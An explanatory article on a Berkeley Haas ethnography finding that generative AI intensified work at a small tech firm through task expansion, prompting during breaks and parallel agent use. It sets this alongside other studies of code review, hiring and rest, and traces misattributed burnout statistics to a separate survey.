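# Task expansion and workload creep in the Berkeley Haas study of generative AI at work

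## The company, the fieldwork and what kind of evidence it gives

In February 2026, two researchers at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley, published *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* in the *Harvard Business Review*, a magazine for managers. The article (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) draws on eight months of fieldwork at one company. It reports that employees who used generative AI (software that produces text, computer code or images from written instructions) worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work run into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Companies often adopt generative AI on the promise that staff will finish their work sooner and have time left over, but that did not happen at this company.

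Such a change is generally called work intensification, which means that people put more effort into their working time by working faster, taking on more tasks or pausing less. Ranganathan and Ye also count work that spreads over more hours, which needs different evidence because it adds working time rather than effort per hour. They use "workload creep" to mean the gradual, often unnoticed growth of a person's total work as small additions become normal.

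### The company and the researchers

The company is an unnamed US technology firm with about 200 employees. According to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, it offered AI subscriptions to all staff and required no one to use them. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* adds that the tools were commercially available. Most other details about the firm, such as what it sells and whether it was growing at the time, don't seem to be public.

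Because AI use was voluntary, an order from management cannot explain the extra work, though colleagues or rising expectations may still have created softer pressure. Voluntary use also weakens the evidence, because the people who took up the tools most eagerly may have been the most inclined to take on more work anyway.

Aruna Ranganathan, the senior author, is an associate professor who came to Haas from Stanford in 2021. ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, lists work and technological change among her fields. Xingqi Maggie Ye is a doctoral student at Haas. Ye appears to have done most or all of the fieldwork, judging by an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley Haas. That interview is the fullest public description of the method by either author.

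### Eight months on site

The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, so it covered people using the AI tools of that year. Isarta puts the visits at two days a week, which would come to roughly 70 days of observation. Ye told Counts about watching how people structured their days, how they moved between tasks and which tools they used for each kind of work. Ye also attended meetings and joined in everyday conversation, and heard how staff talked about AI, came to treat it as normal, or argued over it.

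Alongside the observation, Ye conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a set of topics but lets the conversation follow what the person says. Ye asked people to walk through their workflows and then reflect on what had changed since AI arrived: what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, how they divided their time, and how they felt at the end of the day. The interviewees came from engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Fortune* report, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*. If each interview was with a different person, they covered about a fifth of the staff. Ye does not tell Counts how the interviewees were chosen, and a sample of keen users would give a different picture from one that included people who had tried AI and dropped it.

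It is unclear whether the researchers also tracked internal communications. Moth states that they did in *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*, but Ye does not mention it to Counts. This matters because message timestamps would help show how much work moved into the evening.

Ranganathan and Ye began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to people's workload or reduces it, Ye says, and wanted to understand how it was shaping everyday work. During their observations and conversations, they noticed a pattern in how much effort people were putting in that did not fit the usual story of time saved. This makes it less likely that they went in looking for bad news, but it also means that the observations that suggested AI adds to workload are also the evidence for it. A proper test would need different people, ideally at another company.

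### Three forms of intensification and the terms they require

A prompt is an instruction that a person types or speaks to an AI system. An AI agent carries out a task over several steps with little supervision. When asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, it may search the code, write a change, run the tests and try again if they fail. The person can do something else in the meantime, but someone still has to check the result.

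Several of the study's examples come from software teams, whose members work on a shared body of code. Someone who wants to change the code submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues read it before it is accepted. This reading, called code review, takes time and usually falls to experienced engineers. Vibe coding means producing software by describing it to an AI, with little or no reading of the resulting code. A person with no programming training can now submit a pull request this way, and the reviewer may be the first person to read the code closely.

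Ye described three main forms of intensification to Counts:

- **Task expansion:** workers took on tasks that had belonged to other roles or that nobody would have attempted before, as when product managers began to write code.
- **Blurred boundaries:** work entered moments that used to be pauses, because people sent prompts over lunch, just before meetings or in the evening.
- **Parallel work:** people kept several tasks going at once and left some of them to AI in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings.

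### What an ethnography can establish

The study is an ethnography. In this method, which comes from anthropology, a researcher spends a long time among a group of people, watches them, talks with them, and writes an account of how they live or work and what they make of it. Ethnography is good at showing how a change happens. A researcher who is on site week after week can see other people's code take up more of an engineer's afternoon, and can ask about it the same day.

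This closeness matters particularly for activities such as sending a prompt over lunch, which would not appear on a timesheet. According to Isarta, staff seldom regarded such moments as additional work, so a questionnaire about workload might have missed them.

Long contact with people also reveals mixed feelings. Ye was most surprised by a contrast within people's own accounts. While prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. When they considered their work as a whole, some described being busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. A survey with a single question about satisfaction could have recorded either answer, depending on when they responded.

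An ethnography cannot measure the average effect of AI on workload, which is the average difference between how much people work with AI and how much the same people would have worked without it. Nobody can observe the second amount directly, so researchers usually estimate it from a comparison group of similar workers who do not get the tools, preferably chosen by lottery. In this study, everyone had access and there was no comparison group. The account of work before AI seems to rest largely on what interviewees remembered.

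That leaves room for other explanations. A commenter on tianpan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, a discussion among people who describe themselves as engineering managers and engineers, suggests that a company of this size was probably changing anyway, and that AI may only have made an existing shift in roles more visible. The argument relies heavily on an assumption, since the commenter has no information about the company, but the study's design can't rule it out. The best evidence against it is the reasons workers gave. Built In, a technology news site, quotes the researchers as writing that AI made doing more "feel possible, accessible, and in many cases intrinsically rewarding". Such reasons are evidence about causes and fit the timing, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison, since people often misjudge why their habits have changed.

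For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, conducted 66 interviews about how AI is changing work, covering 58 companies that use it. That gives far more breadth than a study of one company, but there was little more than one interview per company, and nobody spent months watching what the interviewees did. Field experiments compare workers with and without a tool in their ordinary jobs, so they can estimate its average effect. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment among knowledge workers that found time savings but no detectable change in the mix of tasks people did.

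That result appears to conflict with task expansion, but both could be true. If a minority of workers widen their jobs a great deal and the rest hardly at all, an average over thousands of people may show no change while an observer in one office sees a striking one. The tools and the companies also differ. The Berkeley study can offer other workplaces an account of a mechanism and the conditions in which it operated, which were free access to AI and roles loose enough for one person to try another's job. Where licences or strict procedures fix who may do what, as they do in much of medicine, there should be less task expansion however good the tools are. The study gives no basis for estimating how large the change would be anywhere else.

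### Figures that do not belong to the study

The company has 200 employees, and many retellings make it sound as if the study measured all of them. ITPro reports that the researchers followed the working habits of 200 workers. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a blog post that takes its title from the article and helped to spread the findings, the software developer Simon Willison calls it a study of 200 employees. Ye observed parts of the company's working life and interviewed some of its staff, and nothing in Ye's description suggests that anyone measured each employee's workload.

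The more serious error concerns percentages attributed to the study. The Interview Guys' *AI Burnout Is Real*, on a careers site, states that 83% of workers in the study reported a heavier workload because of AI. It also reports AI-related burnout among 62% of associates and 61% of entry-level workers, compared with 38% of top executives. ypyl's *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* lists the same numbers as key findings. Ye's interview with Counts contains no percentages, and neither *Fortune* nor ITPro attributes any to the study.

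The numbers match a survey by DHR Global, an executive search and talent advisory firm, which questioned 1,500 white-collar workers in North America, Europe and Asia. DHR Global's *The Burnout Problem Leaders Can’t Ignore* reports that 83% of respondents felt at least some burnout, from any cause. The other three figures are the shares at each level who said that burnout made them less engaged in their jobs. None of the four measures the effect of AI on workload. The dates also suggest that the numbers came from this survey rather than the Berkeley study. Smith's *DHR Global* (2025) reported the survey in *IndustryWeek* on 25 November 2025, before the Berkeley fieldwork had ended and more than two months before the Berkeley article came out.

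The mix-up probably began with writers who discussed the survey alongside the study. The opening post on tianpan.co correctly credits the 83% to DHR Global, but presents the figures by seniority as results "by month six of the study". Later versions are less accurate. ypyl gives the 38% for top executives as the figure for managers, which was 48% in the DHR survey. The writers might have doubted that these figures came from the study, since a company of 200 has only a handful of top executives and a percentage of so few people would mean almost nothing.

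A newer figure could cause the same confusion. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) has a headline about AI users working up to 90 minutes longer a day, directly above a line about the Berkeley research. The figure comes from an analysis of 9,140 workers at 467 companies by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring workplace activity. ActivTrak measured the workday span, the time between a person's first and last recorded activity, including breaks. Tech Times UK points out that the analysis cannot show that AI caused the difference.

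Two accounts of the study also contain smaller errors. The Interview Guys call it "the Harvard study", but Harvard only published the magazine it appeared in. ypyl reports that many employees burned out as a result, whereas *Fortune* and ITPro say the researchers warned that burnout could follow. Burnout means exhaustion and detachment from work after prolonged stress, and reports of feeling stretched aren't enough to establish it.

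### Research still in progress

Ranganathan and Ye described their research as in progress when they published the article. Willison calls the results initial findings, and ITPro describes the study as ongoing. No fuller paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *What Capital After Labor?*, a June 2026 paper on what companies gain from human talent as AI spreads, cites only the magazine article for this research, and Tech Times UK was still relying on the same eight-month study in November.

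Because there is no paper, readers have only a rough idea of how common each pattern was. ITPro quotes the researchers on what "many workers" noted, and Ye tells Counts that "some" people ran several AI agents at once and that a less happy tone "sometimes" emerged. A full paper could report how many interviewees described each pattern, whether operations staff had the same experience as engineers, and how many people found that AI had lightened their load, a group Ye doesn't mention in the interview.

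## How staff came to do one another's jobs

Task expansion at the company in the Berkeley study began with tasks that people lacked the knowledge to do. A product manager decides what software should do but usually doesn't write the code. One who wants a small change typically describes it in a ticket, an entry in the team's list of pending work, and waits until an engineer has time. Generative AI made it possible to skip the wait. It filled gaps in people's knowledge, ITPro reports, so product managers wrote code and researchers took on engineering work. Designers began to code too, according to the technology news site TechRound, and people attempted tasks they might earlier have put off.

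### From a trial to a wider job

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that people took on more partly because AI made tasks easy to begin. Starting is often the hardest part of an unfamiliar task. Someone who has never written a program has to choose a language, install the tools and learn a good deal before seeing any result. With an AI agent, they can describe what they want and see a result within minutes. They may understand little of it, but deciding whether to continue is much easier than deciding to start.

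Workers also tried "newly accessible" projects with support and feedback from AI instead of their peers, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. This probably removed a check on how much their work expanded. When a product manager asks an engineer a question, the engineer may answer that the idea isn't worth the effort or that someone else is already working on it. An AI system without information about the team's plans is unlikely to raise either point.

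Workers described what they were doing as "just trying things". A trial involves no commitment, so it needs no approval and hardly feels like work. But a successful trial leaves something behind, such as a script that a team starts to rely on or a page that someone has to keep up to date. The next similar request is then likely to go to whoever handled the last one. Ranganathan and Ye write, in a passage that Information Age quotes, that the experiments "accumulated into a meaningful widening of job scope". Ye told Counts that people had come to include more in what they considered "my job". Nobody has published an account of a single employee going through all these steps, so the sequence is partly a reconstruction from what different people said.

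A survey at another company gives some idea of how much new work AI can add. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including data dashboards, documentation, extra testing and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Since they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, the new tasks would make up roughly a sixth of everything they did. Both figures are rough estimates by people whose employer sells the tool, but they suggest that AI creates new work as well as moving existing work between jobs. A product manager who writes code that an engineer would have written may save the engineer some time, but a dashboard that nobody would have built without AI relieves no one, and someone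 has to maintain it.

The same interviews include cases that closely match the Berkeley ones. One engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a system that users never see, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude, and the designers were surprised to learn who had made it. Others said that AI helped them stop procrastinating by lowering the "activation energy" of a task. These were trained engineers moving into a neighbouring field, whereas a product manager who has never programmed has more to learn and is less able to notice mistakes.

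### What non-engineers can build, and where it fails

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman with a background in educational management and no experience of software development built an app for organising school trips. She first completed an online course on Google's AI tools, where she made more than 20 smaller projects. She then wrote a specification, had the AI build the app, tested it and corrected the bugs. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got the app she and her colleagues needed without an expert. Her method was more careful than "just trying things" suggests, but she was determined and had taken a course, so her case doesn't show how most people would fare.

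Anthropic found similar cases in more ordinary workplaces through interviews at 58 companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, mentions a former airport operations manager who built vehicle-tracking software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant wrote a program to monitor filtration rates, and learned only from Claude that it was written in Python. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way but gave up after working out the costs. Huxiu notes that as more non-technical staff build software, companies have to decide who will maintain it.

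Most of these programs seem to be small aids to the builder's own work. Of the about 100 examples of software built with AI that the researchers could classify, 80% automated something staff had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). A spreadsheet script that fails mainly inconveniences its owner, but the product managers at the Berkeley company submitted changes to code that other people depended on, where a mistake can affect every customer and an engineer has to check for it.

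Studies of vibe coding suggest what such a check is likely to find. In *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), novice programmers, including students from other fields, largely agreed that vibe coding suits early designs and prototypes better than finished products. Some had run into problems after trusting the AI too much when they were short of time. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers avoided pure vibe coding and kept control of design and checking. The paper concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to produce complex software by prompting alone.

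That conclusion concerned the tools of 2025, and newer models can do considerably more, but it is still difficult to tell whether the result is right. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a system administrator, someone who keeps an organisation's computers and networks running, estimated that AI might complete "60 to 70%" of a task but said the remaining adjustments took expertise. Better models should reduce those adjustments, but as long as some remain, a person without the expertise has to give the task to a colleague who has it.

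### What reached the engineers

At the company in the Berkeley study, engineers were usually the ones who checked work that colleagues had produced with AI. Ranganathan and Ye report that engineers spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding this work. Besides doing formal code review, they coached colleagues who were vibe coding and finished partly complete pull requests. ITPro reports that this added to already heavy workloads for many of them.

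Most of the effort engineers spend helping colleagues with code is hard to see. The code system records reviews, but not the half hour an engineer spends explaining to a designer why a test keeps failing. When an engineer completes someone else's pull request, the system may still list the other person as its author. A manager who looked only at these records could conclude that the product managers had become more productive and the engineers had slowed down.

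Other companies have had the same problem with documents. A few heavy users of AI in the Anthropic interviews would send their colleagues long AI-generated texts, which people had begun to call "Claude grenades". In one case, an employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. Huxiu points out that the sender may have spent seconds on a message that took the recipient more than ten minutes to understand.

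*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who calls it rude and a dereliction of duty to hand colleagues untested AI-generated pull requests. It also quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, another developer, who asks people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. Both rules make the person who prompted the AI responsible for checking its code. This works well between engineers, but a product manager can only confirm that a new feature behaves as intended, not review its code thoroughly. In the Berkeley cases, the rule would therefore either stop the work or send it to an engineer after all. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on AI creates new imbalances in trust and responsibility among designers, engineers and product managers, and this looks like one of them.

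### An illustration: one request, from prompt to evening

This example is invented, but it includes only the kinds of work that Ranganathan and Ye describe. A product manager wants customers to be able to filter a report by date before they download it, and describes the filter to an AI agent. Forty minutes later the filter works on screen, and the product manager submits a pull request with about 300 changed lines.

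At three, an engineer opens the product manager's code for the filter. Reading it takes 45 minutes, because the code is new to the engineer and the product manager can't explain why it looks the way it does. The filter works, but the code skips the check that stops one customer from downloading another customer's report. The engineer points this out in a comment, and the product manager pastes it into the AI agent, which restores the check but breaks two tests elsewhere. At five they spend half an hour on a call, where the engineer explains the system's permissions. The product manager then has to leave, and a customer expects the filter the next morning, so the engineer finishes it between half past six and eight.

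The engineer has spent two and three-quarter hours on the request. Writing the filter from scratch might have taken about as long, so the AI hasn't necessarily wasted anyone's time. But if the request had been filed as a ticket, it would have gone on a list, and the team might have built the filter next month or never. If the company would have built it anyway, the engineer has lost an evening but will get most of the time back later. Otherwise, all of that time is additional, unplanned work.

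### A test at a company that set out to double its output

Records from another company can show whether reviewers in general have more to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company makes customer-support software for businesses, and it gave staff AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company in the Berkeley study, by contrast, didn't require anyone to use AI.

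The effect of AI is difficult to measure in such a company. Developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Comparing each developer before and after adopting AI would also mislead, because much else changed over those two years, including the target.

He and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a developer's output after the developer starts using AI and subtracts the change, over the same months, among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. In a made-up example, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. Whatever raised the colleagues' output would probably have raised the developer's to 22 as well. That leaves a gain of four pull requests, or about 18%, to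 credit to AI.

The design is "staggered" because people started in different months. The researchers line developers up by their own starting month and not by the calendar, which makes it harder to mistake a single company-wide event for an effect of AI. In their preferred version, the calculation for each developer in each month amounts to this:

log(pull requests) = the developer's usual level + the effect of AI, if the developer used it that month + whatever affected everyone that month + an unexplained remainder

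The logarithm turns the effect into a proportional change. This version gives an average effect of roughly 0.20, which means output is about 22% higher than it would otherwise have been. A looser version, which allows only for a single shift in output after the target, gives 42%. The method assumes that, without AI, the developers who adopted it would have followed the same path as the others, which economists call parallel trends. Output was flat in the months before people adopted AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

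The company reached its goal, as pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. He and colleagues' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

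The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the target and 15.2 in April 2026. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and probably less, because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp that can make a day look like a working day. The share of activity outside a developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11%.

Managers' output rose the most when they adopted AI, by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers, depending on seniority. He and colleagues suggest that AI let managers who had shipped little code contribute more. This is the result in the data closest to the task expansion Ranganathan and Ye describe, in which people whose main job isn't coding start to write code. But there were only 42 managers, and they had written so little code before that the increase was still small in absolute terms. The 86% figure also comes from the looser version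 of the calculation, and a stricter one might well reduce it.

### Where the extra code went

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

Human code review became less common and less detailed. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

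So the code waiting for each reviewer doubled, but a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number of pull requests each reviewer looked at rose by about 60%, and the number with comments by only about 10%. Engineers at the company in the Berkeley study seem to have spent their own time reviewing the extra code, while much of it went unread at this larger company. Other companies will probably do some of both, depending on how much unread code they are willing to accept.

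The quality measures didn't get worse. The share of reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because something went wrong) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers also didn't have to fix bugs unusually often after submitting AI-written code. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems. People can also only revert the mistakes they notice, and fewer people were reading the code.

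The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, rather than being assigned at random. A developer who decided in the same month to adopt AI and to work harder would make AI look more effective than it is. The size of the gain also depends on the method. Two stricter calculations, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't yet started, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These methods may understate an effect that grows over time, but their results leave the direction of the effect more certain than its size.

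The review figures are even weaker evidence because they describe one company over time, with no comparison group, so changes in company policy may account for part of the shift. The study also didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading or how much they coached colleagues. It therefore supports one part of the Berkeley account, that AI can produce code faster than people can check it, but provides little evidence about product managers and researchers.

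Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in a much larger study of 718 firms. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Finished work, measured by tickets closed once the code was in use, did not clearly increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. If review capacity limits a firm's output, another person who can produce code adds less than it seems, and a product manager who takes up coding may mostly lengthen the review queue.

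### The hires that may not have happened

As their tasks expanded, workers at the company also "absorbed work that might previously have justified additional help or headcount", Ranganathan and Ye write in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish*.

A team usually gets permission to hire by listing work it has no time for. If product managers make small changes themselves, those changes disappear from the engineers' list and the case for another engineer looks weaker. But the engineers then have to review the changes and coach the people who made them, and that work rarely appears on the list. The company can see the work saved more easily than the work added, so it may leave a post unfilled just when its engineers have more to do.

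The word "might" in the quotation matters. A hire that never happened leaves no record, and neither researcher has said how many posts the company decided not to create, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who were there.

Managers elsewhere report something similar. About two-thirds of the companies in the Anthropic interviews were hiring less because of AI, according to Huxiu, and nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal tasks. One start-up said it would need four times the staff without AI. Only two companies had laid people off because automation had eliminated their jobs. The researchers chose the companies for variety, as Faisal notes, so the two-thirds figure doesn't represent businesses in general. All of the companies were paying customers of an AI company, which makes them more likely than most to have found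 a use for AI.

Chen and Stratton provide a stricter test because they measured how many people firms employed instead of relying on what managers said. They found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because companies that hire less shrink only slowly and the firms' records end in March 2026, months before Anthropic published its interviews. A few teams may also have avoided a hire without visibly affecting their firm's total employment. But if AI had already replaced a large share of hiring at the typical firm, some of the effect should have shown up in total employment.

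Companies may change the kind of people they hire before they change how many. Junior staff make up a smaller share of Anthropic's new technical hires than before, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Hiring managers there put more emphasis on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on specialized technical expertise. Human attention has become the scarce resource, as even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most companies, so this may be an extreme case. If the pattern spreads, companies could later run short of reviewers, since people have usually learned to judge other people's code by spending some years writing their own.

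## How work entered breaks and evenings and several tasks ran at once

Staff at the company in the Berkeley study found time for extra tasks partly by using pauses in their work. Ye told Counts that they sent prompts at lunch and in the evening, and Ranganathan and Ye write that staff also sent some in meetings and while waiting for a file to load. Staff also made time by working on several tasks at once.

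### Why a prompt over lunch rarely felt like work

Ten minutes used to be too short for most office work. An engineer had to open the right files, remember where things stood and concentrate, which took up most of that time. A prompt takes seconds to write, and the AI system does the next part by itself, so even short pauses became long enough to start something.

The chat format also made people readier to work early in the morning or in the evening, because typing to an AI feels more like chatting than like formal work, according to heise online's *Study*, a German news report on the research. A one-line message to an AI looks much like a text to a friend, so someone who sends one at nine in the evening may not notice that they are working, as they would if they opened a spreadsheet.

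Workers got into the habit of sending one last prompt before lunch or after hours, reports Tech Brew (2026), a business and technology newsletter. According to Built In, they did this so the AI could work while they were away. Each prompt makes sense on its own, since a minute of typing may save half an hour later. It also seems easy to make a habit of them, because every break is a reminder to send one and finished work is often there when the person returns. But someone has to read that work, and often correct it or ask for more, so a prompt sent at the start of lunch gives people a reason to cut lunch short.

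Ranganathan and Ye write that some workers realised only in hindsight that downtime "no longer provided the same sense of recovery". The delay isn't surprising, because a prompt helps within minutes, while the downside may be a little extra tiredness in the late afternoon, which could have many other causes. The workload also crept up one prompt at a time, so there was no particular day on which lunch stopped being a break.

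### What breaks and evenings off do

Psychologists often explain rest with the effort-recovery model, which *Benefits of Psychological Detachment From Work* summarises. Work activates the body and mind, and both return to their resting level once the demands stop. If people can't disconnect, they recover only partly, start the next day tired and need more effort to do the same job. Over time this can lead to lasting fatigue and poor sleep. On this account, leaving the desk isn't enough if the demands continue. Writing a prompt and judging the answer during a break takes much the same attention as the morning's work.

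Experiments support the general idea, though the effects are small. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples with 2,335 participants in total. Some participants took a break of ten minutes or less between tasks, while a comparison group either kept working or had a different kind of break. Short breaks increased energy by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, so a typical person who took the break would feel more energetic than about 64% of the comparison group. They also reduced fatigue by 0.35 standard deviations.

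The effect on performance was only 0.16, which could be due to chance. Short breaks didn't measurably improve performance after demanding mental tasks. Longer breaks helped more, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovery from very draining tasks may take more than ten minutes. For people who write or review code, losing part of lunch may therefore matter more than losing the half-minute it takes a file to load. But nearly all the breaks in these experiments were free of work, so the experiments can't show how much a few minutes of prompting would reduce a break's benefit.

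*Lunch breaks unpacked*, by Trougakos, Hideg and colleagues, comes closer to that question by examining how lunchtime activities affect tiredness at the end of the day. According to HuffPost's *Work-Life Balance Study Shows Personal Choice Is Key*, 103 administrative workers at a large university reported how they spent their lunch breaks over ten days, and their co-workers rated how tired they seemed at the end of the day. In an earlier version of the research, Trougakos and colleagues linked relaxing lunches to less fatigue and working lunches to more. They also linked socialising to more fatigue, which they hadn't expected.

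Working through lunch was less tiring for people who were free to decide. It may therefore have tired the Berkeley workers less, since nobody told them to prompt over lunch. The lunch study also can't fully separate the effect of working through lunch from that of a busy day, because people probably do it most when they have a lot to do, and those days would tire them anyway.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, cites research from the University of Texas at Austin in which low-effort pauses of five minutes raised productivity by 7.12%. Lunch breaks lowered productivity when people returned, because they had disengaged from the task and needed time to get back into it. Writing a prompt before lunch might reduce that loss by keeping the task in mind, but it would also make the break less restful.

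The relevant research for evenings is on psychological detachment, or not thinking about work during time off. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*, combined 91 samples with 38,124 employees. Those who detached more reported less exhaustion and fatigue and better sleep, with small to medium correlations. Detachment had no significant link to physiological signs of stress, and it went with lower creativity, so thinking about work at home has some benefits. These correlations may partly arise because exhausted people find it harder to switch off. *Understanding the Detachment–Strain Relationship* gives better evidence of which came first because it measured people twice, two years apart. Those who had detached more were less likely to feel exhausted in the long run.

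*My Mind is Working Overtime* points out that people can fail to detach from work because they are thinking about an interesting question as easily as because they are worrying about a conflict. Someone who prompts an AI in the evening because an idea seems exciting may enjoy it, but they still haven't detached from work in the sense this research measures. It is less clear whether pleasant thoughts about work are as tiring as unpleasant ones.

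### How several tasks came to run at once

Running several tasks at once became attractive as AI took on longer tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used screen recordings of developers working on 44 tasks and found that they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. One developer used Twitter while waiting. An AI agent may instead work for several minutes or much longer, and a person with nothing to do in the meantime can easily start a second agent.

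For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at one research organisation who had volunteered as experienced users of parallel AI coding. Idle time while an agent worked consistently led them to open another session. Eight of them usually had three sessions running, and on average they did 45% of their coding this way. One recalled an old joke about programmers who can't work because their code is compiling, or being turned into a program the computer can run. That excuse no longer applied to this developer, who had five or six sessions open and was almost always answering an agent's question or redirecting it.

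At the company in the Berkeley study, people wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, or they ran several agents at once. They also revived tasks they had long put off because AI could "handle them" in the background, according to the article passage Willison quotes. Part of the appeal was feeling that they had a "partner" to help them get through their work.

An agent is only partly like a partner, because the person who hands it a task remains responsible for the result. A colleague would take on that responsibility, and the person could usually forget about the task until the colleague came back. Starting three agents therefore means being in charge of three more tasks. Old tasks add to the load, since a bug that has sat on a list for a year takes up no one's attention until an agent starts on it. Then somebody has to answer questions about it and decide whether the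 fix is good enough. In the same passage, Ranganathan and Ye describe the result as constant switching of attention, frequent checking of AI output and a growing number of open tasks. People felt they were always juggling, even though the work felt productive.

All 14 people interviewed by Long and colleagues described a similar burden. One could not remember what they had told the AI in another window. Others found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and had done nothing since. Another learned that when two agents change the same parts of a program, reconciling their work can take longer than doing the tasks one after the other. They all kept working this way, so they presumably thought it was worth the trouble.

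Leaving an agent to work alone isn't an easy solution either. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used AI agents daily. The participants found it hard to predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which sometimes worked but mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to another work task while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Switching away fragmented their attention and left them somewhere between rest and work.

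In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that much of this is new. He compares prompting AI during breaks to the arrival of smartphones, and running several tasks at once to having too many browser tabs open. The smartphone comparison is a good one, but the tab comparison is weaker because an AI agent, unlike most open tabs, may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, which gives people a reason to keep checking.

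### What switching costs

People who return to a task need time to recall what they were doing and what comes next. Researchers call this delay resumption lag, and it occurs even when people choose to switch. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents add a second burden, because people have to monitor the first task while they work on the next.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, an experiment on office-style tasks, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The Berkeley workers similarly described feeling productive and stretched at the same time. A manager who looked only at output would miss this strain. But the researchers imposed the interruptions, whereas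 people who run several agents choose when to start them. A short experiment also can't show how long anyone could keep up the faster pace.

Workplace studies have found less encouraging results on speed. Hospital emergency departments are useful to study because doctors there switch tasks constantly. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a review of studies in that setting, links interruptions to delays and a higher mental workload.

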